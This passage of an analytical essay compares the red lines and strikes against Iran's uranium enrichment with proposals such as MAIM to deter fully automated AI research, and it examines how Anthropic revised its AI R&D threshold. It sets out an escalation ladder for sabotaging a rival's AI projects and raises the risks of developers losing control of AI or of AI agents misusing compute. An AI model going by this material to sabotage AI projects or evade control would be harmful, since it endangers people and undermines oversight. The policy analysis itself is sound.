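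In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA singled out the Isfahan enrichment plant, which Iran had declared the day before the first attack. The agency said it was "increasingly concerned" that Iran had not let it inspect the plant or see the design, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency does not know exactly where the plant is, what condition it is in or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel complex where much of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent is thought to be.

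If they are right, Iran may have its uranium and a place to finish enriching it inside the same mountain. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) presumes that the agency is worried about Iran moving uranium towards the plant. But the bombing may have wrecked the plant, and there is no public evidence that it ever operated.

Iran answered that it could not discuss inspections amid "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by the American president to attack its nuclear sites again. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme. It promised to resume meeting its obligations when conditions allowed. Grossi had already rejected this argument in February, saying that Iran could not make its legal duties depend on the removal of threats.

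The threats are partly a convenient excuse. Iran cut back inspections in 2021, four years before the strikes, and after the strikes it admitted inspectors to undamaged sites despite the threats. But it also has a real reason to hide the uranium, because an accurate inventory with locations could help Israel or the United States choose targets if it leaked.

By December neither side was in a hurry to negotiate. Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal. A week earlier he had defended the bombing and told reporters he would do it again because "it's the only answer". In an interview reported on 6 December, Araghchi said Iran was willing to talk, but the United States must first meet Iran's seven demands or take confidence-building steps. He added that Iran was better prepared for a war than it had been for the last one.

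### Did force restore the limit?

The argument that the strikes worked starts with how quickly Iran could have produced weapons-grade uranium in June 2025. The Arms Control Association estimated then that Iran could make enough for one bomb within days and for eight to ten within weeks. Inspectors would have noticed quickly, but other governments might not have had time to respond. There has been no confirmed enrichment in Iran since the strikes, which years of Security Council demands and sanctions had failed to achieve. Iran has also lost the facilities it would need for later steps toward a weapon, such as making uranium metal.

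There is no public sign that Iran has carried out its threat to build a bomb. Its officials had said that attacks on nuclear sites, attacks on Iranian soil or threats to the state's existence could lead Iran to reconsider its policy of not building one. Israel and the United States have since done the first two and, by killing the supreme leader, arguably the third. Levite and Dalton report that Iranian officials say they want to keep their nuclear gains without going further.

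The case against the strikes is partly that they left governments knowing less about Iran's program. Before the strikes, governments knew that Iran needed about a week to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, and they could expect inspectors to notice if it started. Now Iran may need anywhere from six weeks to several years, depending on whether it has a working cascade and can still reach its uranium. It is probably further from a usable weapon than it was, but a small hidden effort would be harder to detect. The next decision to attack might rest on satellite images of trucks and on intelligence that few people can check.

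The bombing may also have made Iran want a bomb more. Levite and Dalton think Iran's leaders could reasonably conclude that stopping short of a bomb left them open to attack, especially when they compare themselves with North Korea. This is plausible, but it is not evidence that they have decided to build one. They also have reason to fear that Israel would discover an attempt to build one and strike before they finished.

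The damage to diplomacy is easier to show. A threat gives a state a reason to comply only if complying makes it safer. Both attacks came during negotiations, when Iran had not openly crossed the 90 percent limit or built a weapon. Iran therefore has less reason to trust an American promise not to attack than it had in 2015, at a time when it is demanding an end to the threats before it lets inspectors back in.

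## 2025–2026: proposals to deter fully automated AI research

Three months before Israel first bombed Iran's enrichment plants, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the United States and China could deter each other from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A government that tried to win the race would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without suffering devastating retaliation. Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

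### Why a rival's lead would seem intolerable

The proposals start from the claim that a state with superintelligence could speed up all of its military research at once. It might learn to track a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, and build defences that could stop any missiles left after a first strike. The rival could then no longer threaten nuclear retaliation, so the leading state could attack or coerce it.

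The leader might also lose control of its own AI, which would endanger its rivals as much as itself. Rival governments therefore have reason to fear the project whether or not the leader keeps control, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to disable it before the outcome is known.

All this assumes a large gap between the leader and everyone else. In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, objected that China was only about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal American models if it wanted to. (Both work on AI policy at a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.)

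A six-month lead would matter much more if AI took over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from research in which AI assists people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI system, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. In theory, the copies would match the output of a million researchers. Even if overall progress sped up only tenfold, ten years of development would take one year. A country that reached the same starting point six months late would be behind by the equivalent of five years of development at the earlier pace.

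### What rivals would threaten

The threatened response starts with spying and becomes more violent if milder measures fail. The paper sketches an escalation ladder:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their devices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Attacking data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
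| Physical attack | Bombing data centres or their power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening assets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state would struggle to protect its data centres. Missiles can reach any data centre above ground. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

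*Superintelligence Strategy* calls on governments to keep the standoff stable with measures borrowed from the Cold War. Each side would explain its escalation ladder, build data centres away from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Inspections would help rivals avoid attacking a data centre that only ran consumer services. The paper presents MAIM as a description of incentives that states already have, and denies advocating attacks. But it urges states to expand their means of sabotage, so MAIM is also a recommendation. The paper's long-term hope is for fully automated AI research to proceed slowly under international supervision.

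The paper draws several of its examples from nuclear programmes. It compares covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. It also says governments should treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, by counting them and keeping them away from terrorists. That is a different problem from deciding how far a rival power may advance. The paper notes that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, which supports the claim that governments consider prevention when they fear a rising rival. But the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

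### The proposed trigger

*Superintelligence Strategy* mostly describes the target of an attack as a "destabilizing" AI project. It calls defining thresholds a "wicked" problem, one without a fixed solution. It rejects "artificial general intelligence" as a test because AI advances unevenly and might master calculus before it can drive a car. It favors watching for three specific capabilities instead: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research.

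Hendrycks was more definite in a post on X, where he called a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research "an example red line". He thought such an effort would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. The choice of red line follows from the argument, since fully automated research could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Hendrycks and colleagues also think a developer that pursues it at full speed will probably lose control.

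### Getting there gradually

The most systematic criticism came in April 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI does not object to threats of force as such. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had called in 2023 for an international moratorium backed, if necessary, by airstrikes on data centres. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence:

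| Condition | MIRI's assessment of MAIM |
|---|---|
| A rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the line | The line comes about as late as possible and leaves little margin for error |
| The threatening state can monitor the line | Even developers cannot predict what their next model will do |
| It can communicate the line clearly | Progress is smooth, so a rival can advance in slices |
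| It is able to carry out the threat | Sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it |
| It is willing to | Overt attacks risk escalation, so its will is in doubt |
| The punishment outweighs the gain | A delay is a small cost if the prize is world dominance |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Fear could make leaders either cautious or reckless |

MIRI considers the red line the biggest problem. It borrows the nuclear term "breakout" for the distance between an acceptable use of AI and a decisive one. Nobody proposes bombing AI systems that a company uses to develop software autonomously. But if similar systems did AI research, they might soon give their owner a weapon such as a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. MIRI doesn't estimate how long this would take, but thinks a rival would need to monitor and respond faster than seems practical.

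There would also be no obvious moment to intervene earlier. MIRI expects AI to speed up researchers by a smoothly growing amount, so a developer could hand over one part of the work after another without a clear violation. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, and that this is arguably the start of the self-reinforcing cycle.

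A government could instead draw the line at the capabilities that would make full automation possible. But a model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too, so this limit would cover a lot of ordinary progress. Developers also keep improving models after training, for instance by giving them better software to work with. A foreign government would have to judge this through spies. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, but MIRI finds this circular, because the threat takes effect when a rival crosses the line, and outsiders can't tell when that happens without inspections.

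MIRI also doubts that sabotage would work well enough. It estimates that Stuxnet affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In two tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them.

MIRI would put the limit much earlier, on making advanced chips or on concentrating the computing power needed for the most capable models. Chip factories and large data centres are physical sites that outsiders can count, so this limit would make both monitoring and sabotage more practical. MIRI accepts that it would delay other benefits of AI. Like the demand that Iran enrich no uranium, the limit would be clear but would forbid a lot of harmless activity.

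Wildeford and Delaney raise a similar objection by comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, they argue, and the victim knows at once that it has to respond. They ask what level of AI development would be too much for China if the United States moves gradually towards superintelligence. The critics make AI look more exceptional than it is. Their contrast holds for nuclear strikes, but MAIM would punish the building of something, so a nuclear weapons programme is the closer comparison. Wildeford and Delaney say in a footnote that the line there, the building of a bomb, is also "quite clear and visible". It was not very visible in Pakistan, where American officials argued for years about what counted as possessing a device, or in South Africa, which built its bombs secretly.

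In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, August 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that it is hard for one government to track another's progress in AI. Spies and satellites can follow chips, computing power and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data, which are much harder to observe. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a strong model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals. Arnold adds that research could move faster than intelligence agencies can follow, and that the work is spread across many laboratories and sites. Spying to check a rival's progress also looks much like spying to steal its methods, so surveillance could itself raise tensions.

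The United States might mistakenly sabotage a Chinese chip stockpile meant for an ordinary national cloud service, or it might miss a new model design and fail to act. Arnold thinks the fear of missing something would push both sides to strike early, since each would know the other was reasoning the same way.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation had made a related argument that spring. In a passage Mazarr quotes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they predicted that each side would scrutinize the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" because the critical moment would be so hard to identify. They feared that states would attack on the basis of poor intelligence. They also doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state that halted its own project would lose it just as surely as if rivals had sabotaged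 it.

### The reply

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered these critics in September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that MAIM does have a red line, and that disruption would clearly be warranted if a rival state had a huge fleet of AIs "fully autonomously engineering the next generation of AI". They say most projections put superintelligence months to years after that point, long enough for rivals to act. Adam Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, and Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which published both Arnold's essay and this reply.

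Somebody inside the company might well recognize full automation, but it is less clear that a foreign government could distinguish it from nearly full automation. A laboratory that kept a dozen people to approve the AIs' experiments would arguably not have crossed the line, and its data centres would look the same from outside. The word "fully" therefore leaves a developer room to automate nearly everything else first, even though it makes the line sound precise. Hendrycks and Khoja partly concede this when they say that inspections could support earlier red lines if recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, but they don't say where those lines would be.

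Their second and, to them, more important answer is that deterrence doesn't require a precise line announced in advance. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently". No rival has taken down the US power grid. Courts likewise enforce rules against "unreasonable" conduct without listing every example. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later essay by Delaney, one of the original critics, adds that NATO has never specified exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before an ally shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot.

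These examples show that a vague threat can deter, but governments facing a blackout or an aircraft over Estonia only have to decide whether the event was serious enough. With AI research, they would also have to work out whether anything had happened. A vague red line would also make it easier for a government to let a violation pass, as with the deliberately imprecise red lines proposed against Iran.

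Hendrycks and Khoja expect regular talks between governments to reduce the vagueness over time, as each side explains how it would respond to particular developments. This seems sensible and would take little effort to try, but it would not solve the problem of verification. Reagan's officials discussed the five percent limit with Zia for years, and he denied enriching past it.

If talks fail, a state could use early sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja envisage mild interventions followed by harsher ones, so that the rival can still back down. Delaney also thinks China would begin with cyberattacks and leave time to negotiate. But the original paper presents covert sabotage as useful because training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, so the rival may mistake an attack for bad luck, in which case it would miss the warning. It might also recognize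 the sabotage and still not back down. Two days after the damage at Natanz in April 2021, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the objection about poor intelligence applies to any race for superintelligence. They argue that states would spy on one another and consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that agreed escalation ladders and inspections would make mistakes less likely. This reply is partly reasonable, but governments that have publicly committed to preventive sabotage would probably prepare for it more seriously and find it harder to hold back.

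They also lower the standard that MAIM has to meet, arguing that it can be useful even if a determined rival races anyway. The rival would have to spend money on protecting its project and might choose less risky methods than full automation, and its refusal to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions. This is their best answer to the objection that a rival loses no more if its project is sabotaged than if it abandons the project, though it describes slowing a rival more than deterring it.

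### Preemption and the comparison with Iran

Hendrycks and Khoja think their critics rely too much on the comparison with MAD, which was only meant as a teaching aid. MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to explain why the difference matters. Suppose a nuclear power is considering a first strike. The strike costs I to attempt and has a probability π of disarming the enemy, which would be worth V. If it fails, retaliation does damage D. The attacker is indifferent when:

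πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I is 1 and D is 100, victory must be worth at least 102 to justify a strike with a 50% chance of success, and at least 910 if the chance is 10%. A reliable ability to retaliate pushes π, the chance of success, towards zero, so no realistic prize is worth the risk and both sides can wait.

In the model's race to artificial general intelligence, by contrast, the winner dominates the loser in every field, so the loser cannot retaliate. The loser also suffers if the winner loses control of its AI. Waiting is therefore no longer safe, and the paper concludes that nuclear-style deterrence fails. MAIM avoids this failure only if the rival acts before the leader finishes, so it depends even more on recognizing the right moment.

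Writing three months after the American strikes of June 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja cite "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts" as a real case of preemption. In some ways, Iran is a better comparison than MAD. Its opponents moved from covert sabotage to open bombing, roughly as the escalation ladder describes, and they attacked over the combined effect of many advances, not a single violation. This supports the claim that states will use force without a precise red line.

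The attack on Iran's enrichment plants is weaker evidence for deterrence. American presidents had threatened Iran for two decades, and it still built up enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for ten bombs. The attack showed that the threat was real, but only after the threat had failed to prevent most of what it was meant to. The threat was also far from mutual, since Iran had no nuclear weapons and could not have bombed American enrichment plants in return. China could respond to an attack on its data centres in kind, or with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear policy of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would also risk nuclear retaliation if it sabotaged an American project.

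The aftermath of the bombing fits MAIM least well. Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation", in which states accept inspections because of the threat of sabotage. Iran has instead kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, citing continued threats as one reason.

### Later proposals and official positions

Some later writers argue that the threat should be dropped because progress will be gradual. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through "a thousand incremental steps", at different speeds in different fields. In that case, no single step would let one state dominate the others, and there would be less need for a red line. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and make their societies harder to damage.

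Mazarr is right that a slow transition would make a preventive attack less tempting, but his argument depends on progress staying gradual after AI takes over the research, which Hendrycks and colleagues dispute. Even if research were automated step by step, progress could accelerate suddenly once people were no longer the bottleneck. Mazarr also acknowledges that leaders might act rashly if they came to believe in a decisive threshold.

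In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, propose making the AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack. They too draw on the Cold War, but on the developments that made a first strike pointless. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends nearly the opposite, keeping data centres vulnerable. A resilient industry would be harder to attack by mistake, but also harder to stop if it did begin a dangerous recursion.

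AI researchers disagree about red lines. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), even supporters saw problems in applying them to autonomous research. One participant thought that the more concrete a line is, the less closely it tracks the risk. A rule about the number of AI agents, for example, would be easy to state but might have little to do with how fast research was accelerating. Another described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", and a third worried that drawing a line early would hold back useful work.

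Delaney puts the odds of MAIM working at about 25 percent, which he gets by multiplying three estimates: a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. These figures are personal guesses, but they show where he sees the doubt. He calls recursive self-improvement "quite fuzzy and continuous" as a red line, but thinks a frightened China would more likely than not act.

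Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would become much more likely if the rival's AIs were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of self-improvement. A threat to attack is therefore most believable when little time is left to carry it out.

Official statements have so far focused more on winning the AI race or protecting against foreign AI than on deterring automated research. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as declaring, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky 2026), China's state security minister warned in September 2026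 that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. As reported there, he did not threaten to sabotage American laboratories if they automate their research.

Some American specialists want Washington to deter the attacks that MAIM relies on. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda, called for a national AI deterrence strategy to fill "a significant gap" in US policy. The government would commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state stole model weights or attacked American AI infrastructure. It would keep a detailed and largely classified version of the strategy for its own officials and publish a shorter, vaguer one for its adversaries. Under this policy, China would have to expect punishment even for the lower steps of the MAIM ladder, whatever American companies were doing with their AI.

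## 2025–2026: applying the enrichment precedent to AI research

For most of the dispute over Iran, other governments could measure its uranium stockpile and calculate how far it was from weapons-grade. A government that drew a red line at AI research automation would have much less evidence of how close anyone was to crossing it.

| | Uranium enrichment | AI research automation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed unit of progress | Enrichment level, kilograms and SWU | None; several measures that can disagree |
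| Known endpoint | About 90 percent U-235, 25 kg for a first bomb | None; full automation is a stage, not a weapon |
| Calculable work remaining | Yes, given the stock and the centrifuges | No |
| Inspectors | The IAEA, where a state lets it in | Evaluators whom companies invite |
| Civilian use | Reactor fuel, mostly below 5 percent | Almost every step has commercial value |
| Reversibility | States can dilute uranium and dismantle centrifuges, but engineers keep their knowledge | Developers can switch off chips, but keep their models and methods |
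| Does progress speed up further progress? | Barely; enriched uranium does not build centrifuges | Yes, if AI systems help to create better ones |

In 2015 negotiators could convert a target of one year's breakout time into limits on centrifuges and uranium, but no equivalent conversion exists for AI. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a developer divides its computing power.

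The share of research that AI performs seems the closest equivalent to an enrichment level, but it would be less informative. Uranium enriched to 60 percent has had 98 percent of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. If AI does 60 percent of a company's research, nobody can calculate how much work remains to automate the rest, because the other 40 percent might be routine approvals or the judgement that everything else depends on.

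AI developers also have a better civilian explanation than Iran did. Iran struggled to say why it needed so much uranium enriched to 60 percent, but a company has a real commercial reason to automate its own research, because its investors and customers want better models sooner.

By late 2026 AI was doing much of the work at Anthropic but had not replaced its researchers. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that the company merged into its production software. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3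 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds METR's tentative guess that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The benchmark estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. In November Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to replacing all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

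Outsiders know this much because Anthropic gave METR access, but the company also controlled what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Iran had no such control over inspectors' reports, though it could keep inspectors out of a plant. The estimate also depended on models that Anthropic had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that progress had kept its old pace apart from a single jump. A foreign government would start from roughly that position unless its spies could learn more.

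### Anthropic's changing threshold

AI companies have already tried to define limits on this scale. Their safety policies describe levels of AI capability and what the company will do when its models reach them. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) reports that by early 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon had policies covering AI systems that improve AI. Google DeepMind's policy defined the danger as misuse of models that can accelerate AI progress, which results in someone obtaining or spreading other powerful models unsafely. Anthropic's policy is the most useful test case because the company logs its revisions and has now declared that it has met its own threshold.

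| Date | Anthropic's threshold for AI research | What it promised |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development | Not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards |
| March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating progress | The same, with more detail on the safeguards |
| February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Its own safety plans, but no unilateral promise to pause |
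| April 2026 | Doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not merely researchers' productivity | Unchanged |
| July 2026 | As in April, but not met if overall progress is steady or slowing | Unchanged |

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. It had made that promise in its original 2023 policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

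In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argues that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

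Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has or will soon have a model past the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to make a strong case for safety, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are as good. In the more likely situation, where several companies are close together and some are careless, it has not promised to delay, although it says it would strongly consider pausing.

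Anthropic's argument is reasonable, and governments make the same one about unilateral restraint. But the company acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and it already had competitors in 2023, when it made the original promise. By 2026 the promise was much closer to constraining the company. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for AI research, but admitted that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that the model had. The current policy has no separate level for automating entry-level research, but it has a separate threshold for AI systems that could sabotage important work, which covers some of the same risks.

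METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

The later revisions also made the threshold harder to meet. Doubling researchers' productivity is easier than doubling the rate of progress, because research also needs computing power and has diminishing returns. The July version excludes cases where AI has greatly sped up the work but other factors have slowed it down, leaving overall progress steady in appearance. Anthropic said that it wanted to identify the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, and that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". That may well be true, since an unchanging pace would be weak evidence of runaway improvement. Still, Anthropic narrowed the definition twice within five months, while its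 models were approaching the threshold.

Even specialists with access to the company's data could not agree on whether it had crossed the revised threshold. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, the company called an overall speedup of more than two "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters no more than the 131st tonne of Iran's heavy water. Anthropic's best task-based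 evaluations for automated research had also saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to tell them apart, according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), the company also admitted that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards, and that it might rewrite the policy. Zinner reports that Anthropic announced in a further filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall pace, not on what it had observed from current ones.

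Anthropic declared the threshold met earlier than a strict reading of past results would have required, so it did not simply move the threshold to avoid crossing it. But nothing public suggests that it paused, and it said only that it was "evaluating the implications". Some of its promises also refer to a model that crosses the threshold, whereas the announcement concerned the company's general rate of progress. Anthropic had just judged that its newest released model did not qualify, so it is unclear which of those promises now apply.

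A company's promise also differs from a threat between states. Anthropic set the limit, measured itself against it and chose the consequence, so no rival had to decide whether to attack, and the promise didn't depend on anyone believing that one would. Its retreat in February is therefore weak evidence about whether the United States or China would enforce a red line. It is more useful as evidence about the difficulty of measurement, since a foreign government would have to make the same judgement with worse information and an uncooperative subject.

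### Thresholds without penalties

In 2024 a group of scientists from several countries called for a simpler limit that would bar any AI system from improving itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues objected that nobody had established what counted as meaningful approval. They ran a two-day workshop with 20 participants. The resulting paper, written by researchers at Chinese and Western institutions, defines two thresholds.

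Developers reach Threshold One when AI agents automate most of their internal research and engineering. The test is whether a developer would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers. This test needs no unit of measurement, and managers could probably make a sensible guess at the answer. But no company will run the experiment, and the answer would depend on how long people had to readjust to working without AI. An outside government would have to guess what the managers' estimate was.

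AI agents cross Threshold Two if they could improve enough within about a year to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would have to improve this much with less than 100 times the computing power of a leading training run, and with help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. This threshold is much closer to what a rival state would fear. Like breakout time, it is a forecast, but analysts can calculate breakout time from things that inspectors have counted. Clymer and colleagues propose no metric for Threshold Two because developers may not be able to tell whether a gradual trend will continue or fade.

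They describe both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". Before the first, developers should understand how their AI systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents misusing computing power. Before the second, they should tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks and protect their software against theft. Most of these measures take more than two years to prepare, so the thresholds work as deadlines. A developer can prepare without knowing exactly when a threshold will arrive, but a state that threatens sabotage needs to know. In 2025 even the American and British testing institutes examined models only before public release and had no way to track those that companies used internally.

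### What would replace breakout time

The nearest substitute is the time a rival would need to gain a decisive advantage if it secretly sped up its research. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this for an agreement in which two countries pause work on more capable AI. One is six months behind. If it secretly resumes while the leader stays paused, it advances through its own research and by picking up methods that the leader has already developed. In the simplest version, the time it needs to catch up is:

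T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Here G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. The follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so the last part of the gap takes longest to close. In Gan's full model, where research also speeds up, the follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag.

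Catch-up time shrinks during the pause, even if both countries comply. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret project that starts later has more of it. Catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 months after two, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed. Inspectors who needed ten months to notice cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause, but not a year later. Iran's new centrifuges similarly shortened its breakout time in 2013, while its stock of 20 percent uranium stayed under Netanyahu's limit.

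Shorter catch-up times require more monitoring, and countries will pay for only a limited amount. With the costs and benefits that Gan assumes, an agreement stops being worthwhile once catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. More equal rivals have less time. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months. If the two were level and getting ahead at all was decisive, no amount of monitoring would deter cheating.

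These numbers illustrate a mechanism and do not predict how long a real agreement would last. Gan takes the lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and himself chooses how much each country values winning. He also assumes that catching up is decisive, which it may not be. In one of his simulations, the follower overtakes a leader that pauses for a full three years, but the leader still reaches the final level of capability first.

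The punishment in the model is also milder than sabotage, since the other country only resumes its own research. Even that threat is not always credible. In the scenario's estimates, a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, so a leading country that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting than to race, until about six months of safety research had lowered that risk.

Acceleration alone can use up the time a rival has to respond. Suppose that, at its old pace, a developer would need 24 months of research to reach a capability the rival considers intolerable, and that the rival needs three months to detect what is happening and decide what to do.

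| Constant speed-up | Time to finish | Time left after detection and decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 21 months |
| 1.5 times | 16 months | 13 months |
| 3 times | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10 times | 2.4 months | None; the developer finished about 18 days earlier |

Three months is a reasonable allowance for a review, since METR's assessment took eleven weeks with Anthropic's cooperation and the IAEA took 67 days to settle its questions about the uranium particles enriched to 84 percent at Fordow. A developer working at ten times the old pace would finish in less than the eleven weeks METR took.

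Work that would take 24 months at the old pace would take between about 8 and 18 months if research ran 1.3 to 3 times as fast, the range METR considered unsurprising. The speed-up would probably not stay constant. If research started at twice the old pace and doubled in speed every six months, the same work would take about 7.5 months, rather than the 12 expected if the pace stayed at double. The 24-month figure is invented, and no formula can replace it with a real one. Disputes about Iran's breakout time under the 2015 deal, by contrast, started from a centrifuge count that both sides largely accepted.

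### Four ways to draw the line

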